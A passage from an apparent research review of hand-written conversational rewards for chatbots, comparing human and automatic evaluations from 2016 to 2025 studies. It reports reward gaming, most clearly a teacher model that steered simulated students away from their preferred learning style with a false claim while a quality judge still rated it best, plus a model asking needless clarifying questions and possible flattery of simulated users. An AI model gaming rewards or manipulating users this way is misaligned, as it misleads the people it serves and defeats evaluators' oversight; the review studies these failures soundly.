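The trained dialogue-act bot's lead over the rebuilt bot shrank from 3.5 turns in simulation to 1.0 with people. The gain from its reinforcement learning shrank less, from 0.51 turns to 0.34. One likely reason is that changing the topic worked very well on a copy of the bot. After training, 94% of simulated conversations contained a change of topic, compared with 48% of conversations with people.

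Length is also an imprecise measure of quality. In one printed chat, the trained bot asked whether a pharmacy sold a slimming powder and what it cost. The tester said yes, and that the powder wasn't expensive. The bot then asked the same thing again, which ended the chat after ten turns. Nobody rated the chats, so we don't know whether the testers enjoyed the extra turns.

Nobody chatted with the plain model either, so the chat test can't show whether the 2016 training made conversations with people longer. The rebuilt 2016 bot did beat the plain model in the reading test.

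By contrast, adding the 2016 rewards to a stronger bot seemed to make it worse in Bao and colleagues' rebuild, described earlier. The two results are compatible if the rewards help a mostly dull bot and harm one that already writes decent replies. But two rebuilds by rival teams, with different data and code, aren't enough to establish that.

### Scores that compare a reply with a person's

Researchers often scored these bots automatically. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) lists the evaluation methods used in 20 papers on open-domain chat. Fourteen reported BLEU, the measure of shared wording, and two had no human evaluation.

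The forum experiment shows that such scores can be misleading. One of them, embedding average, averages the word vectors in each reply and measures how close the result is to the same average for the human reply. The plain model scored highest on this measure of all the bots tested, although the judges liked it least. After reinforcement learning, the dialogue-act bot's BLEU score for single words rose from 6.23 to 6.77, but its share of senseless replies also rose.

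Liu and colleagues had found only a weak link between such scores and human ratings of replies in Twitter conversations, and no reliable link for any score in conversations from a technical help forum. The Twitter result depended partly on punctuation and very common words. When they removed these, the rank correlation for the two-word version of BLEU fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

In one example, a Twitter user says they have never felt sadder, and later thanks someone for caring. The proposed reply is "i know, i'm just so happy for you". It got high word-vector scores, perhaps because "happy" has a similar vector to "welcome", a word in the human reply.

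Word overlap is therefore poor evidence against a reward-trained bot as well as for one.

### One reply or a whole conversation

A bot can give a good single reply and still be very bad at conversation. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues give an example in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*. A bot answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine on its own, but in a live chat the same bot had already apologised several times and told a sad user that it didn't want to know.

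Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested six pairs of bots. One bot in each pair had extra training to keep track of emotion and meaning. Crowdworkers compared single replies from the two bots, while other people chatted with a bot for at least three turns and then rated it from 1 to 7.

When judges compared single replies, 27% to 39% of the comparisons were ties. The judges agreed poorly, with a median kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.18 for bots trained on film dialogue and 0.12 for bots trained on Reddit. In one pair, the bot with the extra training won 36.9% of comparisons on quality and lost 36.6%. After live chats, people rated that bot 4.4 for diversity and the other 3.6. They also rated its quality higher, 2.3 against 2.0, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all six pairs, the extra training improved the ratings significantly (p = 0.003).

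So the near-tie on single replies in the 2016 test doesn't rule out a difference that people would have noticed while chatting.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also built a cheaper substitute for live chats. They combined several formulas, including ones for sentiment, questions and similarity of meaning, with weights fitted to human ratings. When applied to conversations between copies of a bot, the combined score correlated strongly (above 0.7) with people's ratings of the bots, but none of those bots had trained on the score. The researchers warned against optimizing it on conversations written entirely by one model, and recommended a fixed or external partner instead. When some of the same researchers used several of these formulas as rewards, as described earlier, people rated the trained bots below the original.

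### Five ways of judging the same bots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared ways of collecting human judgments on the same bots. They compared their main bot, a version of Blenderbot with 2.7 billion parameters, to the same bot without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and one trained on Reddit but not on conversations collected for training chatbots.

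The table shows the main bot's win rate on the question of which partner people would prefer for a long conversation. For the methods where people rate one bot at a time, Smith and colleagues calculated the win rates by comparing random samples of ratings.

| How people judged | No minimum length | Smaller bot | Reddit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted, choosing between two replies each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
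| Read two chats between a bot and a person | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Read two chats between copies of a bot | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Chatted with one bot, marking each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Chatted with one bot, rating it at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

The main bot won 93% of the time against the Reddit bot when people chose between replies during a chat, but 70% when they read finished chats. When asked which bot sounded more human, people chose the main bot 93% of the time with the first method and 54% with the second. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is much more obvious to the person it answers than to someone reading the conversation later. Part of the gap between methods comes from the scoring, because the 93% is the share of whole conversations the main bot won, and its share of individual replies was 82%.

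Readers were better at noticing that one bot wrote longer replies, because they saw two conversations side by side. Someone who talks to only one bot has nothing to compare it with.

These results are fairly reassuring about one part of the 2016 test. On this question, win rates from reading conversations between copies of a bot were always within 5 points of those from reading its conversations with people. But unlike these bots, the 2016 bot had practised on copies of itself, and the forum experiment suggests how much of an advantage like that can disappear with a human partner.

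### Less repetition without reinforcement learning

Several hand-written rewards were meant to make bots repeat themselves less, ask more questions or use rarer words. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) controlled the same features directly and tested 28 versions of a bot. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns, playing characters who were getting to know each other, and then answered questions about it, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

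One method changes only the search for a reply. At each step, the program scores a possible next word w as

log p(w | conversation, words so far) + weight × feature(w)

The repetition feature is 1 if the word would complete a word pair the bot used in an earlier turn, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 has the same effect on the score as making the word 33 times less probable. The main version also banned the bot from reusing content words.

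Without any control on repetition, 47% of the bot's word pairs had appeared in its own earlier turns, compared with 5% for people. With the control, a few lines of code that run while the bot is writing, this fell below 1%. The rating for how much people enjoyed the chat rose from 2.29 to 2.82, most of the way to the 3.04 that human partners scored.

To control how often the bot asked questions, See and colleagues trained it with an extra input, from 0 to 10, that set the target share of replies containing a question. They could then choose the share for a whole conversation and leave the timing to the bot. All of these versions also had the repetition control.

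| Replies with a question | Enjoyment | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| 17% | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| 49% | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| 66% | 2.99 | 3.11 |
| 80% | 2.87 | 2.94 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 |

Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the peak at 66% may be due to chance. People seem to have tolerated almost any number of questions. Even when the bot asked one in nearly every reply, only 12% said it asked too many. But See and colleagues thought people might be less patient if their task weren't to get acquainted.

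Repetition mattered much more. The uncontrolled bot asked a question in 81% of its replies and scored 2.29 for enjoyment. The bot with repetition control asked questions in almost the same share of replies and scored 2.87. This fits Saleh and colleagues' results for their two question-rewarded bots. People disliked the one that kept repeating its question and liked the one that varied it.

Making the reply closer to the message didn't help. See and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity between word vectors, much as some of the coherence rewards did. Enjoyment fell from 2.97 without this control to 2.83, 2.42 and 2.06 as they increased its weight. At a high weight, the bot answered a question about getting coffee with a list of drinks. The researchers had read 100 examples beforehand and thought a moderate weight made the bot less likely to ignore the user, but the crowdworkers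 who chatted with it rated it a slightly worse listener.

The test of rare words shows most clearly that the result can depend on how the bots are judged. People who chatted with a bot that used rarer words rated it 2.94 for interest, compared with 2.84 for the version with only the repetition control. See and colleagues then showed other crowdworkers pairs of conversations from the same experiment and asked which bot was more interesting. The bot with rarer words won 75.5% of about 300 comparisons.

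Readers can therefore prefer one bot by a wide margin even when the people who talked to the bots barely noticed a difference. The 72% to 12% result for Li and colleagues in 2016 also came from side-by-side reading, so the difference in how pleasant the bot was to talk to may have been much smaller.

See and colleagues didn't train a bot by reinforcement learning, so their work doesn't show which approach is better. It does mean that a reward that reduces repetition has to beat a simple search rule that does the same, and few of the reinforcement learning studies included such a rule.

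### Scores from Alexa users

Crowdworkers are paid to chat, which may make them more patient than ordinary users. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) reports scores from 1 to 5 given by owners of Amazon's Alexa speakers who chose to talk to the bot. The bot used a policy to choose among replies suggested by 22 components. The study shows how live ratings behave, but it doesn't test hand-written rewards, because its rewards came from crowdworkers' labels or users' scores.

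In the first test, with about 200 users per policy, the policy trained by Q-learning on simulated conversations had the highest average score, 3.15. The other five, including a simple hand-written rule for choosing replies, averaged between 2.74 and 2.86. A policy trained with a form of REINFORCE scored 2.86 but had the longest conversations, averaging 37.5 turns against 30.3 for the Q-learning policy. The margins of error on those lengths overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

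Serban and colleagues tested these two policies again over the following weeks. The earlier winner scored 2.92 against 3.06 in the second test, then 3.06 against 3.03 in the third, and neither difference was significant. The researchers thought the users had changed, with fewer children taking part as the summer holidays ended and more people having tried rival bots. Smith and colleagues similarly found that ratings of single bots depended heavily on the day they collected them. A lead of 0.3 points in one week may not last into the next, and most of the studies of hand-written rewards had only one round of testing.

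### The studies side by side

The table covers the main human tests of hand-written rewards, with the work on direct control in the last row for comparison. If a study tested several versions, the table gives the result for its combined reward or main method. The studies used different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Reward | Baseline | Judges | Chatted or read | Result |
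|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2016) | Ease of answering, information flow, coherence | Re-ranked bot | Crowdworkers | Read | Single replies 40% to 36%, conversations 72% to 12% |
| Xu and colleagues, rebuilt 2016 bot | The 2016 rewards | Plain model | 3 native speakers | Read | Senseless replies 39.3%, against 47.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, own bot | Length and relevance | Same bot before | 3 native speakers, 5 testers | Both | Senseless replies 34.1%, against 27.9%; chats 5.58 turns, against 5.24 |
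| Zhang, Lan and colleagues | Coherence | Bot with no reward | Annotators | Read | Grade 3.08 to 3.30, against 2.78 (Weibo) |
| Shin and colleagues | User's predicted sentiment | Bot with no reward | Crowdworkers | Read | Relevance 3.59, against 3.17 |
| Bao and colleagues | Persona facts and coherence | KG-Net | Crowdworkers | Read | Won 65, lost 17 |
| Sankar and Ravi | Ease of answering | Same bot before | 3 judges per reply | Read | More relevant, 43% to 27% |
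| Mesgar and colleagues | Persona consistency and language quality | Same bot before | 7 people | Read | Plausibility 3.50, against 3.33 |
| Saleh and colleagues | Five combined scores | Starting bot | Crowdworkers | Chatted | Total 14.49 (VHRL) and 13.84 (REINFORCE), against 14.27 |
| Jaques and colleagues (2019) | Seven combined scores | Original model | Crowdworkers | Chatted | Total 14.67, against 18.59 |
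| Jaques and colleagues (2020) | Combined scores | Original model | Crowdworkers | Chatted | Total 12.18, against 16.03 |
| See and colleagues | None (repetition and question control) | Same bot with no control | Crowdworkers | Chatted | Enjoyment 2.99, against 2.29 |

People who chatted with the bots rated the rewarded bots about the same as the others in one study and clearly worse in two. In most of the tests where people only read the bots' output, they preferred the rewarded bot.

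The readers weren't necessarily wrong. Both of the clear losses come from bots that learned from recorded chats, which is harder than practising in simulation, and that difficulty may explain much of the damage. The reading tests also tended to measure the quality that the reward targeted, such as consistency with a persona, while the chat tests added up ratings of several qualities. A reward can improve the targeted quality without improving the total. The reading results from Sankar and Ravi and from Mesgar and colleagues deserve some weight because both studies compared the same bot before and after training, so a better network can't explain the gain.

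People preferred the original model in both studies. These losses deserve weight because Jaques and colleagues were testing their own method and had every incentive to find an improvement.

*Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023), a later paper that used larger models, reports a more favourable result. Human judges rated a bot trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data well above its baselines, mainly because its replies were more diverse. Agreement among the judges was only fair (kappa about 0.29). The paper introduced a new way of exploring possible replies during training, so the result is better evidence for that method than for any particular reward.

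## What became of hand-written conversational rewards in large language models?

Dull replies became less of a problem around 2020, in bots trained without any of the rewards described so far. Researchers used much larger networks, chose their data more carefully and changed how the bots searched for a reply. Designed rewards came back in 2025, when several groups used them to teach large language models to ask useful questions, comfort people or stay in character.

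### Larger networks and a minimum length

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google trained a bot called Meena by maximum likelihood alone. It had 2.6 billion adjustable weights and learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversation. It read up to seven earlier turns, whereas the 2016 bot read two.

They asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. To show why the second question mattered, they built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges rated 70% of this bot's replies sensible and none specific. For DialoGPT, the Reddit bot from the copying experiment, the figures were 62% and 39%.

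The overall score is the average of the two percentages. When people chatted freely with the bots, Meena scored 72%. The full version, which added a filter and a tuned search, scored 79%, 23 points higher than the existing chatbots in the test. Human partners scored 86%.

The versions of Meena that predicted human replies better also got higher scores, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in their scores. This counts against the view that maximum-likelihood training caused dull replies, since the same objective worked much better with a bigger network and more data. But all the versions belonged to one family of bots, and the filter and search added 7 points without changing the training objective.

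Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, put more emphasis on how the program searched for its replies. They found that two networks with the same perplexity could give very different results depending on the search method. Their bot, Blenderbot, had up to 9.4 billion weights. It learned first from Reddit and then from a smaller set of conversations in which crowdworkers showed personality, knowledge and empathy. Small versions trained on both could match or beat larger ones trained only on Reddit.

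Meena drew several replies at random and kept the most probable. Blenderbot went back to beam search but added a minimum length, so it couldn't choose the end marker until the reply had a set number of tokens. This ruled out a bare "I don't know", however probable it was. Another rule stopped the bot from repeating any sequence of three tokens from the same reply or from earlier in the conversation.

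In pairwise comparisons with Meena, people found Blenderbot more engaging 75% of the time and more human 65% of the time. These results don't separate the effects of data, size and search. Smith and colleagues later tested the minimum response length separately and found that its benefit depended heavily on how people judged the bots.

Larger networks alone probably weren't enough to eliminate dullness and repetition. Roller and colleagues wrote that they reduced both problems without solving them, and their own bot still overused certain phrases.

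### A penalty on overused words

Researchers also found a way to discourage repetition during training without a reward. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adds a second term to the maximum-likelihood loss. At each step, the training program makes a list C of unwanted words, and the loss becomes

−log p(correct word) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the words c in C, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, an unwanted word adds 2.30 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and only 0.01 if it is 0.01. Training therefore most strongly discourages the unwanted words that the bot is most likely to use.

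Roller and colleagues made the list by counting the word sequences their bot generated during training and picking those it used more often than people did. A phrase comes off the list once the bot uses it no more often than people do, so the bot gains nothing by avoiding it altogether. The 2016 information flow score had no such stopping point.

The penalty also applies to particular words, which avoids the credit-assignment problem. But like the 2016 formulas, it requires researchers to decide in advance what counts as a fault.

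The original work on unlikelihood training reported less dullness and repetition without worsening perplexity. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the method to chatbots, which repeated themselves less, copied less from the conversation and used more rare words. With labelled examples of contradictions, the method also made the bots more consistent. Roller and colleagues, who built Blenderbot, called their first experiments with it inconclusive, so it probably doesn't explain much of Blenderbot's success.

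### Why designed rewards came back

Rewards learned from discriminators (networks trained to tell human replies from a bot's) began to replace hand-written formulas, and rewards learned from human preferences later became the standard for large language models. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke gave the main objections to hand-written rewards in *Dialogue Generation* (2018). Such rewards take a lot of work to maintain, carry over poorly to other subjects and can become less accurate as conversations get more complex. It is also hard to decide what a good reward for open-ended chat should include.

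These objections are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test them because they included only bots with learned rewards and bots with no reward. Using a discriminator didn't always improve the results. On a scale from 0 to 2, judges gave the plain model 0.40, the 2017 discriminator method 0.39 and the best new method 0.54.

Learning from human preferences usually rewards one reply at a time, a weakness the 2016 group would have recognised. A model trained this way learns to answer a vague request immediately, even when asking a clarifying question would serve the user better. Re-ranking had the same limitation.

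### Looking two turns ahead

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to help people write documents and code and solve maths problems. Although these are tasks rather than chit-chat, the reward is the closest of the recent ones to the 2016 idea of judging a reply by the conversation that follows it.

For each candidate reply, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and continues the conversation for up to two turns. Its instructions tell it to be vague at first, to make occasional mistakes and to pursue a goal that the assistant can't see. The program simulates three continuations, scores each conversation and averages the results. The score is

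task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score measures success, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second term is a penalty for long conversations, capped at 1. The last term is a rating from 0 to 1 that a language model judge gives.

If a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, the assistant can guess at the details and write one immediately, or ask which details matter. The scores below are invented, with λ at 0.0005 as in the coding task.

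| | Writes code at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Task score in the three continuations | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Tokens in each | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Length penalty | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Interactivity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average reward | −0.50 | 0.87 |

The paper describes a real case much like this. A judge that rated only the immediate reply scored the finished-looking but incorrect code above the question, while the reward that accounted for later turns scored the question higher.

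In simulated tests, Wu and colleagues compared their model with the original Llama-3.1-8B and with Llama-3.1-8B instructed to ask questions. The table shows the trained version that did best on interactivity.

| | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, overlap with the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
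| Interactivity on documents (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity improved by far the most, but the reward itself included a model judge's rating of interactivity. The gains in task success over simple instructions are small. On 200 maths problems, the difference between 12.5% and 16.5% is eight problems, which could easily be chance.

They also tested the model with people, which matters more. Each of 201 crowdworkers worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing.

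| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document 8 or higher out of 10 | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document 9 or higher | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

People also finished about 10% faster with the trained model than with the original, and about 16% faster than with the one told to ask questions. The reported 17.6% increase in satisfaction matches the percentage-point gap in the second row.

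The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people for each of these two assistants. If so, the gap in top document ratings is about two standard errors, and the gap in engagement is a little more. This is decent evidence of a real improvement, and it comes from people who used the assistant for nearly half an hour on average. Few of the earlier studies had comparable evidence.

Wu and colleagues didn't report reward gaming, but one result suggests that the model learned to ask too many questions. When tested on questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One crowdworker complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. The 2016 bot also tended to end on a question.

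### A reward for learning about the user

A conversational reward can also encourage a model to learn about the person it is talking to. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities, without telling the model which.

After every turn, a fixed classifier reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each preference. The teacher's curiosity reward is the rise in the probability of the right one:

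reward = p(true preference) after the turn − p(true preference) before it

Suppose the probability starts at 0.5, reaches 0.9 after the first turn and stays there. The teacher receives 0.4 on the first turn and nothing afterwards, whether the lesson lasts five turns or ten. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the probability itself at every turn, minus the 0.5 expected from guessing. In this example, that reward totals 2.0 over five turns and 4.0 over ten, so the teacher gets more reward by prolonging the lesson.

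This happened in training, where the teacher that was rewarded at every turn held longer but worse conversations. Rewarding only the change fixed the problem. The fix is mathematically justified because a reward of this form, with later turns discounted in the right way, can make the best policy for the original goal easier to find without changing which policy is best.

Another version rewarded the classifier's certainty, whether or not its guess was right. That teacher learned to steer every student towards hands-on activities. When a student asked for stories and games, the teacher answered, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and the student went along with it.

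The table shows how often each teacher beat one trained without a curiosity reward. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the conversations.

| Reward added | Better adapted to the student | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in log probability | 74% | 58% |
| Probability at every turn | 63% | 41% |
| Classifier's certainty | 48% | 65% |

The steering teacher almost completely failed to adapt to its students, despite scoring 48% for adaptation. It won 96% of comparisons with students who liked hands-on activities but only 0.5% with those who liked stories. It still had the best score for conversation quality, because the judge scoring quality wasn't told what the student wanted. A general judgment of quality can therefore miss this kind of gaming entirely.

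The simulated student gave in, which made the gaming easier. A real student might have objected or lost interest, but these comparisons didn't include people.

### A reward for cheering up a simulated user

The reward in *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct parallel to the look-ahead sentiment reward in *HappyBot*. Shin and colleagues used a classifier to predict the user's next mood, while Wang and colleagues had a language model play the user and report a mood from 0 to 100 after every reply. The reward for the whole conversation was the final mood divided by 100.

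Each simulated user had a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. Some wanted practical advice, some wanted criticism, and some wanted to hear that they weren't to blame. This variety should make the reward harder to game, because a reply that pleases one user may annoy another.

The trained model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. The trained model also improved from 37.8 to 62.1 on everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training, but 30% of its conversations still ended with the user in a very low mood.

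The best results required the model to write out its reasoning before each reply. Without this step, training tended to produce safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Like "I don't know", these phrases are generic replies. They fit almost any sad story and don't show that the speaker has understood it.

Wang and colleagues describe their reward as verifiable because the simulated user gives reasons for each change of mood. But a language model still produces the score, and nobody can check it the way tests check a program. The emotional support test also used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the improvement could largely be skill at pleasing that user.

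A second experiment gives some idea of how much. Wang and colleagues built a more demanding simulated user, which revealed less and responded well only to replies that met its hidden wish. They trained and tested models with both this user and the original one.

| Training | Score with the ordinary user | Score with the demanding user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, with reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
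| Ordinary user, no reasoning | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding user, with reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Demanding user, no reasoning | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The best model scored about 20 points lower with the demanding user. Some of that drop is to be expected, because three of the four models scored lower on the second test. But the ordinary user sometimes cheered up after general encouragement that missed the point, which suggests that the 79.2 partly reflects how easy that user was to please.

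More surprisingly, practice with the demanding user made models worse on both tests. Wang and colleagues thought this user gave too little positive feedback for a weak model to learn from. Their explanation is plausible, and the 2016 group had similar trouble finding replies to reward while their bot was still dull.

They also checked whether the model was earning higher scores just by writing more, and found no sign of it. The test can't rule out subtler ways of inflating the score, such as flattery that would work on the simulated user but not on a person.

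### Training the simulated user

All three methods depend on a believable partner. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) worked on making that partner consistent in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that the student in Wan and colleagues' experiment was too easily persuaded to change learning styles, and that simulated patients with depression could be "cured" after a few turns.

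They kept the teacher, therapist or chat partner fixed and trained the model playing the other person. After each line from the trained model, a language model judged whether the line was consistent with the assigned persona, and the reward was 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Compared with the original model, the share of consistent lines rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in lessons and 37.6% in therapy.

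Thirty people rated extracts from conversations to check the judge. The paper's text and tables give different figures for agreement, but in both sets the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This supports using the judge to detect inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether the trained characters seem like real people.

The reward only requires that a line not conflict with the persona, so "I don't know" would usually earn full marks, as would the same sentence repeated on every turn. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't report either fault, but they acknowledged that their reward may punish reasonable changes of mind. For example, a patient who gradually improves during therapy could score lower than one who never responds to anything.

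### How the new designs differ from the 2016 one

None of these four papers cites the 2016 work, so their similarities to it are resemblances rather than documented influence, even though Michel Galley and Jianfeng Gao co-wrote both the 2016 paper and *CollabLLM*. Abdulhai and colleagues do draw directly on other research, citing Wan and colleagues' problem with the student as a reason for their own work and basing their open conversation task on PersonaChat.

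| Work | Who plays the partner | What computes the score | What restrains the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2016) | Copy of the bot | Formulas using fixed networks | Forward part of the coherence score |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with a hidden goal | Task score, length penalty and model judge | Comparison with the starting model |
| Wan and colleagues | Smaller model playing a student | Fixed classifier and a learned reward | Learned reward for conversation quality |
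| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 with a hidden wish | The simulated user's mood | Limited updates and terms favouring variety and imitation |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Fixed model playing a teacher, therapist or chat partner | Model judge | Limited updates |

In the last column, "comparison with the starting model" refers to direct preference optimization, the method used to train the trained version in the simulated tests above. It uses pairs of better and worse replies and has a built-in restraint similar to the KL penalty. "Limited updates" refers to proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update changes the probabilities, though many small updates can still add up to a large change.

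The simulated conversation partner has changed the most. The 2016 bot's partner had the same weaknesses as the bot and no goal in the conversation. A separate model with its own goal can reject a bad answer or correct a wrong guess. But the simulated student who gave up on stories and the simulated user who cheered up too easily were still more agreeable than many people would be.

Scoring has become more flexible because researchers can now describe the quality they want in a prompt. This partly answers the objection that hand-written rewards are hard to adapt to new subjects. These rewards still count as hand-written because the researchers chose what to reward. As with the earlier classifiers, it's hard to predict which replies a model judge will score highly.

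Broken English is less of a risk than it was, mainly because large language models already write well before this training starts. Their fluency also makes it harder to notice when they game a reward. The bot that kept repeating "hunting" had obviously gone wrong, but the teacher that talked students out of stories gave fluent, cheerful lessons.
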